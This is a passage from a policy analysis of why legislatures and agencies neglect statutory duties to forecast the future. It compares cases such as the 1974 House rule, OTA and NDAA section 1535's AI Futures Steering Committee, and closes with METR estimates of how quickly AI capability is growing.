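The budget resolution for fiscal 2025 is more encouraging. Congress adopted it in April 2025, more than halfway through the fiscal year and a month after passing the law that funded the rest of it. The resolution was nearly useless as a spending plan by then, but the majority adopted it because it was a necessary first step towards the bill that contained much of President Trump's domestic agenda. Legislators will produce a document when they need it to get something they want, but nothing they want depends on a committee's forecast.

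The budget record shows that even a well-drafted duty can be met late, but a well-drafted foresight duty would probably not run as late. A budget resolution makes the parties vote on taxes and spending, so members have strong reasons to put it off. Most forecasts are less divisive, and a committee could probably finish one sooner if it wanted to.

### When a court can order a report

Agencies, unlike Congress, have to obey statutes, but courts have been reluctant to supervise their reports to Congress. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Hodel* (1988), California complained that the Interior Secretary had not explained to Congress in enough detail why he rejected proposals to limit oil drilling off its coast. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to judge the explanation, reasoning that Congress had asked for the report and should decide whether it was good enough. The judges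 also feared that many more lawsuits would follow. In a footnote, they wrote that a cursory look through the US Code had turned up more than 150 reporting duties. That was a large underestimate, since GAO had counted 3,065 eight years earlier. The judges left open whether a court could ever review such a duty.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, followed this reasoning in *Guerrero v. Clinton* (1998). In 1986 Congress approved an agreement that let citizens of Micronesia and the Marshall Islands move freely to the United States, and required annual reports on how the agreement affected Hawaii and the US territories. The government sent a report in 1989 but no others before Guam, Hawaii and the Northern Mariana Islands sued in November 1995. Ten months later, the official responsible filed a single report covering the missing years. A lower court found it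 inadequate and ordered better reports. The Ninth Circuit reversed that order because the report had no legal effect on anybody and Congress was free to ignore it.

The islands lost their lawsuit, but they got a report within a year of suing, after seven years without one, and more followed in 1997 and 1998. The officials may have been planning to resume reporting anyway, since in 1995 Congress had begun to give Guam money for the costs of immigration. Still, the timing suggests that a lawsuit can hurry an agency even when the plaintiffs lose.

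The strongest evidence comes from a lawsuit over the Global Change Research Act of 1990, which imposes a true foresight duty. The Act requires the executive to send Congress a scientific assessment at least every four years, including a projection of major environmental trends for the next 25 to 100 years, and to produce a new research plan every three years. By the summer of 2007, the assessment was more than two and a half years late and the plan was about a year late. Three environmental groups sued, and the government argued that only Congress could complain about a report owed to Congress.

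Judge Saundra Armstrong of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Brennan* (2007). She wrote that the earlier plaintiffs had complained that a report was not good enough, whereas these officials had produced nothing. A court can order an agency to take a specific action that the law requires, and the Act specified both the document and how often it was due. She ordered the plan by March 1, 2008, and the assessment by May 31, according to JURIST (2007). The government published the assessment at the end of May 2008.

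The groups could sue only because the Act gives the public a chance to comment on the research plan. By not writing a plan, the government had denied them that chance. The Act doesn't provide for public comment on the assessment, so the judge had to reason that comments on the plan would indirectly shape the assessment too. Another court might not have accepted this reasoning.

Senator John Kerry and Representative Jay Inslee asked to join the case because they needed the documents to write climate legislation. Armstrong refused, holding that the reports were owed to Congress as a whole under the Act and that individual members could not sue on its behalf. Oddly, this meant that private groups could enforce a duty owed to Congress when its own members could not. She pointed out that members could instead seek hearings, subpoenas, cuts in funding or an amendment allowing citizens to sue.

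This is one trial judge's decision, and other courts don't have to follow it. But the officials who had let the deadlines pass for years delivered the assessment by the date the judge set. A court order could only make them deliver the assessment, not ensure that it was good or that a committee read it.

### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra tested whether voters reward disaster preparation. They compared county results from the five US presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending in each county on disaster relief and on preparedness, meaning projects that limit the damage from later disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for increases in relief spending but gave it no detectable credit for increases in preparedness spending.

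Healy and Malhotra also estimated that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented about $15 of later damage. Yet each year from 1985 to 2004, the government spent on average around $3 billion on relief and only about $200 million on preparedness.

Like disaster preparedness, a foresight report is useful when it prevents a problem or makes it smaller. If voters give no credit for flood defences in their own county, they are unlikely to give any for a study of flood risk in 2050. But the voting study is limited evidence about foresight. Relief often reaches people as money, while preparedness may reach them as a drainage project they never notice, so voters may simply have responded to being paid. The votes were also for the president's party, while the duty to forecast belongs to members of Congress.

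Foresight also differs from preparedness in cost. Preparedness competes with relief for money, but a study costs little, so a member can vote for one without giving anything up. This may explain why legislatures keep creating foresight duties and then neglecting them. Voting for the duty looks responsible, but carrying it out takes time that members could spend on things voters notice.

There is some direct evidence that elections distract Congress. Failures to pass a budget resolution have been more than three times as common in election years as in other years, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. Al Gore, quoted by the Wilson Center, spoke of "powerful institutional incentives in the Congress to adopt a short-term horizon" and listed the budget cycle, the end of the fiscal year and the next election.

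Electoral pressure can't explain why some bodies meet their foresight duties much better than others. Finnish members of parliament face elections every four years, yet their committee replies to every government report on the future. Civil servants don't face elections, and their reports to Congress are still often late. Electoral pressure probably makes every legislature less interested in the distant future than it should be, but other factors determine which duties are met.

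Some politicians have a stronger reason to delay than a lack of reward, because a foresight duty can require them to start early on an argument they would rather not have at all. French ministers put off the first review of the bioethics law because they expected a painful debate about embryos.

### Fewer staff, and less time

| | 1970s | 1980s | 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Research Service, all staff | About 360 (1971) | 893 (1984) | About 593 (2017) |
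| OTA, all staff | 42 (1974) | Up to 143 | None |
| Congressional committees, staff as a share of the 1981 level | Not known | 100% (1981) | 62% (2015) |

The Congressional Research Service's staffing figures come from Kosar's *The Atrophying of the Congressional Research Service's Role in Supporting Committee Oversight*. The peak of 893 is uncertain, because he took it from an employee's e-mail and elsewhere gives just under 800 for 1985, but staffing clearly fell. According to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a First Branch Forecast newsletter article, Speaker Newt Gingrich cut spending on committee staff by more than 20 per cent in 1995, and also cut staff at GAO and the research service by more than 20 per cent.

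Head counts don't show how staff spend their time. In fiscal 2016 the research service answered about 62,000 requests, about 52,000 of them by e-mail or telephone. Kosar, who worked there until 2014, thinks this shows how simple most of the questions were. His examples include requests from members' offices for help in answering constituents and a fact sheet for speeches on Martin Luther King Jr. Day. He left in frustration and may have picked the most trivial examples, but the figures come from the service's own report. Congress asked for this work, so the shortage of time for research is partly its own choice.

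People who work in Congress also blame limited capacity. In May 2024, Democracy 2076, which imagines reforms for the country's 300th anniversary, and the POPVOX Foundation, which works to modernize legislatures, tested scenario exercises with current congressional staff, political scientists and futurists. Their *Project Retrospective* mainly concludes that Congress's limited capacity holds back thinking about the future. Praising such exercises without admitting this could seem "out of touch" to staff. The POPVOX Foundation campaigns for a stronger Congress, so one would expect it to favour this explanation, but the staff were presumably describing their own experience.

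The timing suggests that a lack of staff did not cause the neglect of the 1974 rule. The reform that created the rule also tripled the number of professional staff each House committee could hire. When committees took more than two years to say what they expected of the 1980s, they had far more staff than they do today. Signs of forecasting fade after the mid-1980s, when the research service was at or near its largest, about ten years before the big cuts. Today's smaller staffs may explain why nobody has revived the work.

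In other cases a lack of money was clearly to blame, such as the farm survey that the Department of Agriculture abandoned and the survey of federal science that the White House science office never wrote. But Finland's committee manages on very little money, and Britain's environment department cleared its overdue reviews mainly by giving each one a deadline and tracking it. A small budget can be enough if someone is responsible for making sure the work gets done.

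### Wording

The House rule doesn't specify a product, a date or a sum of money. It gives the same duty to nearly every committee, so no chair stands out by ignoring it. Most of the duties that went better were more specific. The five-year outlook, the catastrophic-risk assessment, the global change reports and the European Commission's reviews of data protection law all had a named author and a deadline, and all eventually appeared. The homeland security review also had both, and the department skipped only one round in four.

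Clear wording therefore makes a report much more likely to be written, but does less to make it punctual. A court also needs clear wording to enforce a duty. Judge Armstrong could enforce the Act of 1990 because it required a particular document at a particular interval. Even if a court had power over House committees, it could not enforce a duty to study something "on a continuing basis", because there is no moment at which a committee has failed to do so.

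A precisely worded duty doesn't ensure that anyone reads the result. The 1970 law that gave the Congressional Research Service its present form requires the service to give every committee, at the start of each Congress, a list of "subjects and policy areas which the committee might profitably analyze in depth". This foresight duty specifies who must produce what, for whom and when, and it is four years older than the House rule. According to Kosar, the lists began as a plan that the service and the committees drew up together, and have shrunk to a page of "issues for Congress" on the service's website. First Branch Forecast reports that Congress came largely to ignore them. The law does not require the committees to reply, whereas Finland's government must say what it has done about each of parliament's demands.

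It is also unclear whether vague wording causes neglect. Members who badly wanted forecasts in 1974 would have asked for a document by a set date. Members may have chosen loose wording because support for the idea was weak, which would have led to neglect under any wording. All later attempts to strengthen the duty failed, which supports this explanation.

### Advice that the majority doesn't control

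Some members of Congress regard expert bodies as tools of the other party. Kosar writes that Republicans justified the 1995 cuts at GAO and the closure of OTA partly by saying that Democrats had co-opted both, and that managers at the Congressional Research Service noticed. In 2004 the service told its staff to take a position of "neutrality" in public, but did not clearly define the term. In 2006 an analyst accurately described his own report on whistleblowers to a journalist, and a committee chair objected. The director apparently told the analyst to apologize to his manager or lose his job, and he ended up in another part of the Library of Congress. In 2012 the service withdrew a report on tax policy that some members disliked, then reissued it with the same conclusions but some weaker language. For a time, according to Kosar, managers told analysts not to end a report with a section called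 "conclusion". First Branch Forecast, which describes these incidents, calls for the service to be bolder.

This kind of pressure could do more harm to foresight than closing an office, because nobody would notice it. Frightened staff would still deliver their reports on time, but they would leave out the warnings most likely to annoy somebody, and those may be the most useful ones.

Distrust explains some cases better than others. It influenced the choice of OTA as a target for cuts in 1995, and in 2025 the House appropriations chairman gave GAO's "liberal" projects as a reason for cutting the agency by half. It doesn't explain why committees neglected the 1974 rule. Democrats controlled the House from before the rule was adopted until 1995, and their chairs chose most of the committees' staff, so they had no hostile source of advice to distrust. It doesn't explain the French delays either,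 because ministers there feared the subject and had no quarrel with the experts.

### The case for neglect

A legislator could reply that committees already look ahead in their ordinary work, so a separate duty adds little, and some cases support this. Senator Leahy began asking about the privacy of e-mail in 1984, the year before OTA's report, and the French parliament changed its rule on embryo research in 2013 without waiting for a review date.

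But in both cases, legislators were reacting to something that had already arrived. Companies were selling e-mail, and scientists had been working with embryonic stem cells for 15 years. A better test would be to list technologies that later caused serious trouble and check whether a committee held a hearing on each while it was still easy to act. Committees' activity reports would supply much of the evidence. Without such a test, we can only guess whether ordinary hearings are enough.

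Another defence is that forecasts are wrong too often to be worth a legislature's time. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, reports on more than 80,000 probability estimates that 284 experts made over about two decades. As a group, the experts did no better than simple rules such as assuming that a recent trend would continue. Most of the questions concerned politics and economics, but the technology forecasts in this history also have a mixed record. OTA correctly expected that phones would become easier to track, but then backed the wrong computer network. Finland's 2013 survey underrated neural networks.

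Legislatures have good reason not to base a law on a single prediction. But a legislature that refuses to forecast still makes assumptions about the future, and nobody examines them. In 1986, for example, the US Congress assumed that companies would not keep people's e-mail for long. If a committee had written this assumption down and set a date to check it, the committee could have noticed when the assumption stopped being true.

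The most serious defence of legislatures that don't meet these duties comes from the British academic David Collingridge, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government could change its course easily, but understands too little about its effects to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, companies, jobs and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the 1900s on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. A parliament that tried to anticipate the car's effects in those years might have regulated dust and missed the more serious problems.

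If Collingridge is right, a committee that ignores a new technology may lose very little, because it would have studied the wrong problem. In 2011, the French government made much the same argument against fixed review dates.

Collingridge still thought that governments should act. He advised them to prefer decisions that they can easily reverse, and to look for mistakes and correct them early. This advice supports replacing long-range forecasts with regular reviews, but legislatures neglect those too. His argument therefore gives a legislature a good reason not to write a long-range forecast, but it does not justify missing a scheduled review.

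The dilemma also seems less severe for technologies already on sale but not yet widespread. In 1985 e-mail had few users, and changing the rules would have been easy. OTA's analysts did not foresee today's free accounts, but they had learned enough from studying how e-mail worked and where someone could intercept it to propose a rule for mailboxes that would have held up well.

### Which causes can the evidence separate?

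The best evidence is on the effect of consequences, because some cases allow a comparison in which little else changed. Officials delivered the overdue global change assessment once a judge set a date. French deputies missed both the review date and the expiry date in their 2004 law, but they missed the review date by far longer. British departments cut their overdue reviews by almost half in the months after a watchdog published a league table. In each case, neither the wording of the duty nor, as far as anyone can tell, the voters changed.

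All three comparisons have gaps. The judge and the league table acted on the executive, and no outside body has ever enforced a foresight duty on a legislature, so the lesson for Congress is an inference. The European Commission and Finland's committee also did fairly well without facing any penalty. The Commission's reviews of its data protection law were only slightly late, and the Finnish committee has replied to every report. The Commission had its own law to defend, and the Finnish members receive a regular report and sit on a committee whose standing depends on replying to it. People can therefore meet a duty because it serves their interests, and penalties matter most when they have no such incentive.

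The timing makes it fairly clear that staff shortages did not start the neglect in House committees. It doesn't show why the research service's lists for committees became meaningless. After 1995 the service lost staff, its managers grew cautious, and the committees it served lost power to party leaders. These changes happened in the same years, and any of them could have been the cause.

Two other sets of causes are just as hard to separate. The 1974 rule had both vague wording and weak support from the start. Cases where a legislature wrote a precise duty for a subject it cared little about, or a vague one for a subject it cared about a great deal, would help distinguish the effects of wording and support, but neither is common. In 1995, members wanted a visible cut, some distrusted OTA, and few had ever used it, and each of these would lead to the same vote.

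In the table, "yes" means the evidence in a case suggests the cause mattered, "no" means the evidence counts against it, and "unclear" means it could be either. The table leaves out Finland's committee because it has mostly met its duty.

| Duty | Missing it costs nothing | No political gain from meeting it | Too few staff or too little money | Vague wording | Distrust of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
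| House rule on forecasting, 1974 | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes | No |
| Research service's lists for committees, 1970 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| OTA's duties after 1995 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, in part |
| Five-year science outlook, 1976 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Global change reports, 1990 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear |
| Homeland security review | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
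| French bioethics reviews | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| British reviews of regulations | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | No | No |
| Congress's budget resolution | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

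## Which duties to anticipate advanced AI exist, and are they being met?

The clearest American duty to anticipate advanced AI is section 1535 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 1, 2026, and to report to Congress on its findings by January 31, 2027. The report is not yet due, but by the end of June the Pentagon had published nothing showing that the committee existed. The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to review parts of the law every year, and work on the first review began in 2025. In the US House, much of the recent work on AI's future has come from groups that have no duty under the 1974 rule. No law requires the newest American body, a White House task force, to exist, but it met within a month of its creation.

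### What section 1535 requires

Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and members attach provisions on AI to it because they expect it to become law. The act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, had nearly two dozen of them, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count in *The NDAA* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI, a legal think tank. Section 1535 creates the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The text, reprinted in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee six tasks. In plainer words, it must:

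1. write a policy for testing, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or reach artificial general intelligence (AGI)
2. analyse the "forecasted trajectory" of the models and other technologies that could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
3. assess where adversaries' use of AI may be heading, including any attempt to build AGI
4. analyse how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect commanders
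5. develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with safeguards for human decision-making, an estimate of the resources required and measurable goals
6. analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, and develop defences against it

The law requires the holders of 13 posts to sit on the committee. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it, and the members include the deputy heads of the armed services and the officials in charge of research, intelligence and finance. The secretary may add representatives of "innovation centers", which could bring in people from universities or companies, but the law doesn't require any outside expert.

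The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the report and may put the rest in a classified annex. The section expires on December 31, 2027.

The best feature of the design is that its members are so senior. Agencies have tended to use foresight reports when they needed them to ask for money, and the Pentagon's chief financial officer is a member. The members would also need to persuade only the secretary before acting on their findings. But they have very little time, and Basumallik and colleagues expect them to be tempted to send subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress and put off the difficult disagreements.

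### AGI without a definition or a date

The second task requires the committee to analyse a "forecasted trajectory". The committee could do this by summarizing other people's forecasts instead of making its own, as House committees have arguably been able to do since 1999. Section 1535 does not require a year or a probability, so the committee could write that AGI may arrive within several possible periods, and nobody could ever show that it was wrong.

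Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, had introduced a similar bill, *S. 2604* (2025), in the U.S. Senate in July 2025. It covered only the "current trajectory" of AI, so the final law looks further ahead. The final law also added the quarterly meetings. Congress dropped Rounds's proposal that the strategy consider loans, purchase commitments and partnerships with companies, and instead asked how humans could override AI systems.

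Congress also dropped his definition of AGI, which covered systems with the potential to "match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The final section uses the term four times and never defines it. When DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explained the provision, it used IBM's definition, which requires an AI system to match people across any task. A system that did most office work well but could not run a laboratory might count as AGI under Rounds's definition but not IBM's. The committee can therefore choose a definition that makes AGI seem close or far away, depending on which policy its members already prefer. A good report would state its definition and how its conclusions would change under another.

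Leaving the definition out may have been sensible, because researchers disagree about the term and a fixed wording might have tied the committee to a test that looked foolish a year later. The first task avoids this problem by covering any system "more advanced than any existing" one. This keeps the duty up to date, but the systems it covers change over time. A system that was more advanced than any other in December 2025 may be in ordinary use by the time the report arrives.

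### Has the committee met?

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on March 3, 2026, four weeks before the deadline for setting up the committee. He suggested questions for the committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days. The letter is in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

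All six of his subjects concern competition with China. He asked how well American officials can predict, before Chinese models are released, what those models will be able to do, how they would detect a secret data centre, and whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead. He wrote that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had surprised much of the national security community in 2025.

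Some of these questions are better suited to foresight than the ones the law lists. Although the law doesn't require it, analysts could write down what they expect from the next Chinese model, with probabilities, and compare their forecasts with the model when it comes out. If they did this several times before January 2027, the report could include how accurate the forecasts were.

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing, as of June 30, whether the Pentagon had set up the committee by April 1 or held a first meeting. They don't think this is necessarily worrying, because the law doesn't require the Pentagon to tell Congress or the public about either. They are right that the lack of public information doesn't prove neglect, but it does mean that the Pentagon could miss the first deadline without anyone outside noticing. Congress could easily have prevented this by asking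 for a letter when the committee first met.

Six weeks after the deadline, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and one of the 13 committee members named in the law, gave evidence to the House subcommittee that oversees military technology. His *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes AI targeting tools in use against Iran, 60,000 AI agents working across the department and plans for new data centres, but does not mention the committee, AGI or the report. The omission is weak evidence, since such statements are partly meant to advertise an office's achievements, though it suggests that the committee was not a high priority for him.

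Only 15 weeks separated the law's enactment from the April deadline, and Pentagon officials have told GAO that just assigning a reporting requirement to the right office takes three to six months. A committee that first met on April 1 and then met only as often as required would hold four meetings before the report was due, and one that started in the summer might hold two or three. The six tasks would be a lot for four meetings, since the second alone covers AI models, software agents, brain-inspired chips, cognitive science, infrastructure and new microelectronics.

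Congress also gave the committee no staff or money of its own, so any help must come from offices with other work to do. In an AI strategy memo in January 2026, Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of "not moving fast enough" outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. The memo gives officials more reason to deploy new models than to study how the models of 2030 might go wrong.

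One member, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that AI could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). This could make reports much more punctual, and it seems harmless for a report that mostly updates last year's figures. But a foresight report is valuable largely because senior people work out what they disagree about while producing it. An AI draft based on existing papers would summarize other people's forecasts, which might be enough to comply with the wording of section 1535.

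### Neighbouring duties in the same act

Sections 1533 and 1534 also create AI bodies in the Pentagon. These bodies deal mostly with systems the department already uses or wants to try soon, but Congress put them under tighter supervision than the body created by Section 1535.

| Section | Body | Set up by | Congress first hears from it | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1533 | Team to assess AI models | June 1, 2026 | Briefing within 30 days of the team's creation | December 31, 2030 |
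| 1534 | Task force on safe spaces for trying out AI | April 1, 2026 | Briefing by August 1, 2026 | January 1, 2030 |
| 1535 | AI Futures Steering Committee | April 1, 2026 | Report by January 31, 2027 | December 31, 2027 |

Of these bodies, the committee has to look furthest ahead, but it has the shortest life and Congress waits longest to hear from it. It will expire long before anyone can check what it writes about 2030. The law doesn't require a second report, or anything else from the committee in the 11 months between its report and its end. Basumallik and colleagues hope that Congress will use letters and hearings in that period to make the Pentagon act on the findings, and they think this follow-up could matter more than the report itself.

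Section 1533 could help the committee, since the new team has to develop a standard way of assessing models. But the team's framework is not due until June 2027, after the committee has reported. The required assessments also cover only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and leave out those still in research or testing. They would therefore not cover a small group of specialists trying out the department's most powerful model, although the committee could probably learn the most about what is coming from that group's experience.

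The catastrophic-risk act of 2022 also led to an assessment that included AI, but the next one is not due until about 2033.

The January report may be well timed. It will arrive before Congress starts writing the defence act for fiscal 2028, the natural place to extend the committee. By then Democrats will control both chambers, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts dramatic changes in the leadership and membership of the defence committees. The new chairs did not write section 1535, so they may care less about it, but they have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, and an overdue report would be easy to ask about.

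### The Pentagon's other AI council

The best evidence of how the Pentagon treats this kind of work comes from a related programme. In 2022 the Pentagon published a plan for "responsible AI", its term for making AI systems safe and trustworthy enough for troops to use. The plan assigned each of its 64 efforts to an office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an audit published on October 14, reviews what happened to them.

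By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times (2026). AI officials told GAO that one of the first efforts they finished was having each part of the department appoint a lead on the subject. Other foresight bodies have shown the same pattern, because appointing people is easier than getting them to produce the work.

The department also had a council to discuss problems with responsible AI, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The officials responsible for organizing its meetings said they had been busy with other priorities, including new guidance on generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have helped with. The division in charge had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. Officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during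 a reorganization that had moved the AI office a step further from the deputy secretary.

GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including systems that identify targets. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the responsible-AI principles, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The ten projects can't represent all 378 that the Pentagon reported, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles are in a memo, not a department instruction.

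The futures committee has a firmer basis than this council. GAO warned that the council could lapse again because it had no charter setting out its responsibilities and how often it should meet, while section 1535 sets both for the committee by law. But the committee's members and their staff, like the council's, have more urgent things to do. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations on the charter and on staffing. It had also agreed, at least in part, to an earlier GAO recommendation that it set a timeline for identifying its AI workforce, but as of September 2025 it had not sent GAO any new information since its plan of August 2024. In the October audit, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out this and other earlier recommendations.

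GAO did the review because a Senate committee had asked for it in the report on a 2024 defence bill. The request was not legally binding, but GAO met it more than two years later.

### Counting AI duties across the government

In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University tried to measure compliance with AI duties across the US federal government. They broke two executive orders, from 2019 and 2020, and the AI in Government Act of 2020 into individual requirements, then searched public sources for evidence that each had been carried out. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent. Of the agencies they examined, 88 per cent had not published a required plan on their powers to regulate AI, and roughly half or more had not published a list of the ways they used it.

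The method doesn't distinguish between duties that an agency ignored and duties that it met in private. By the same standard, the futures committee would have counted as unverified in June 2026 even if it had met every month. The real rate of compliance in 2022 was therefore probably higher than 40 per cent, though an agency that was required to publish a list and didn't still failed to comply.

Most of these duties were to manage AI, but one was to forecast. The 2020 Act required the Office of Personnel Management, which sets rules for the federal workforce, to forecast how many AI staff each agency would need in two years and in five. The office still hadn't done so three years later, when a GAO audit in December 2023 recommended that it prepare the forecast, along with 34 other steps across the government. The duty was about as easy as any foresight duty on AI can be, because the Act assigned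 it to a specific office and it concerned the government's own employees.

The number of duties has changed considerably since then, partly because presidents can rescind executive orders. President Biden's order of October 2023 included more than 100 requirements for agencies, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, according to GAO. A later count found 94 government-wide AI requirements and ten executive branch groups that oversee or advise on AI (ExecutiveGov, *New GAO Report Identifies 94 AI Requirements for Federal Agencies*). Unlike the Stanford study, this count did not cover whether agencies had met the requirements. Applying the Stanford method to the 94 requirements would show whether compliance has improved.

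### Europe's yearly review

Article 112 of the EU's AI Act puts the main European duty on the European Commission. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, though most of its rules apply later. It sorts AI by use, banning a few practices and setting strict rules for a list of "high-risk" uses such as hiring and policing. The Commission must review both lists every year and report its findings to the European Parliament and the member states. By August 2, 2028, it must also report on whether the high-risk categories, the transparency rules and the system of supervision need changing. It must report on the whole Act a year later, and repeat both reports every four years.

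In June and July 2025, the Commission held a public consultation to collect evidence for the first yearly review, asking whether either list needed changing. This shows that the Commission began the review, but not that it finished. Article 112 requires the general report due in 2029 to be public but has no similar requirement for the yearly findings. So citizens can't easily tell whether a yearly review has taken place, and Americans face a similar difficulty with the Pentagon's committee.

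The yearly review suits a fast-moving technology and is far more frequent than the four-yearly reports under the EU's data protection law. But it looks at lists of uses, so if a model became much better at, say, finding weaknesses in computer systems, neither list would reflect this until somebody had thought of the use and decided that it belonged there. The Commission can also comply by concluding each year that nothing needs to change.

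In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Omnibus. It delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, for some systems and August 2, 2028, for others, and banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Parliament and the member states added the ban, which was not in the Commission's November 2025 proposal. This is only one case, but it suggests that politicians responding to a scandal can change the list of banned practices faster than a scheduled review does.

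Unless the 2028 evaluation is also postponed, the delay will leave the Commission with less experience to evaluate. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, which would have given it two years of experience. It will now have eight months with some systems and none with the others.

### House committees since 2023

Under the 1974 rule, nearly every House committee already has a duty to study the future of AI in its own field. But the most visible House study of AI in these years came from a task force of 24 members, half from each party, which the Speaker and the Democratic leader appointed in February 2024. It finished its work that December, when it published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. The rule did not apply to the task force because it was not a standing committee, so its members had no duty to update the report as the technology changed.

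Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026). Their lobbying is at least an argument for holding them to the rule, because a chair who claims AI in banking or health for his or her committee can hardly object to a request for the committee's forecasts on the subject.

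In November 2026 a bipartisan group also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members. Like the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, it is voluntary and sits outside the committees, but it plans to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when AI systems malfunction or are compromised. That rapid response is useful, but it would begin only after something had gone wrong.

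Better evidence on the committees themselves will come from their activity reports for 2025 and 2026, which are due by January 2, 2027. AI was almost always in the news in those years, so if committees recorded no forecasting, lack of interest in the subject could not be the reason.

### Bodies that the president creates

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force", a White House task force on AI headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). At its first meeting later that month, the task force agreed to work on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". According to NDTV, it will commission a report on these risks from the president's council of science advisers and set up ways for AI companies to warn the government about breaches. The members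 did not discuss new laws or rules.

The task force already has a clearer public record than the committee that Congress ordered ten months earlier, because the White House published an account of its first meeting that includes what the members said they would do. This fits the wider pattern of officials doing promptly what they want to do, and it shows how quickly the executive can act on AI when the president cares. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Congress had given the Pentagon's assessment team until June 2027 to finish the framework for judging such models.

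But none of this is a foresight duty. No statute sets a date for the science advisers' report or entitles Congress to see it, and the president can drop the task force at any time. Biden's 2023 order was much more detailed and lasted 15 months. If the committee under section 1535 misses its legal deadline of January 31, the defence committees can call in the deputy secretary, whom the law makes responsible. The science advisers would break no law by never reporting, though members of Congress could complain.

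## How could a duty to anticipate advanced AI be written so that it is met?

AI changes too fast for studies that take one or two years, so a duty to anticipate it should require short reports on fixed dates. It should also make one named person responsible for the reports and set an automatic consequence if they don't arrive. None of the current American proposals does all of this, and none requires Congress to respond to the reports it receives. The House could write such a duty into its own rules on January 3, 2027, when the new Congress meets.

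### How much changes during a study

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task the model has a 50% chance of completing. In 2026 both the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic estimated that time horizons were doubling about every four months. At that pace, the horizon grows 64-fold during a two-year study and about 23-fold during an 18-month study, the length typical of OTA. If the best model could do a two-hour task when a committee ordered a two-year study, the best model by the time the study arrived could do a 128-hour task, more than three weeks of full-time work.

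The pace of AI progress is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but it was about seven months over the whole period since 2019.

| Time between request and report | Growth if the horizon doubles every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
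| 1 year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 71 times | 23 times | 6 times |
| 2 years | 296 times | 64 times | 11 times |

The trend could also slow or stop. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Most of its tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for many jobs. A horizon 64 times as long does not mean 64 times the effect on employment or security, the effects a legislature needs to know about. But even on the slowest of these trends, the models in use when a two-year study came out would have a horizon more than ten times as long as the models it began with.

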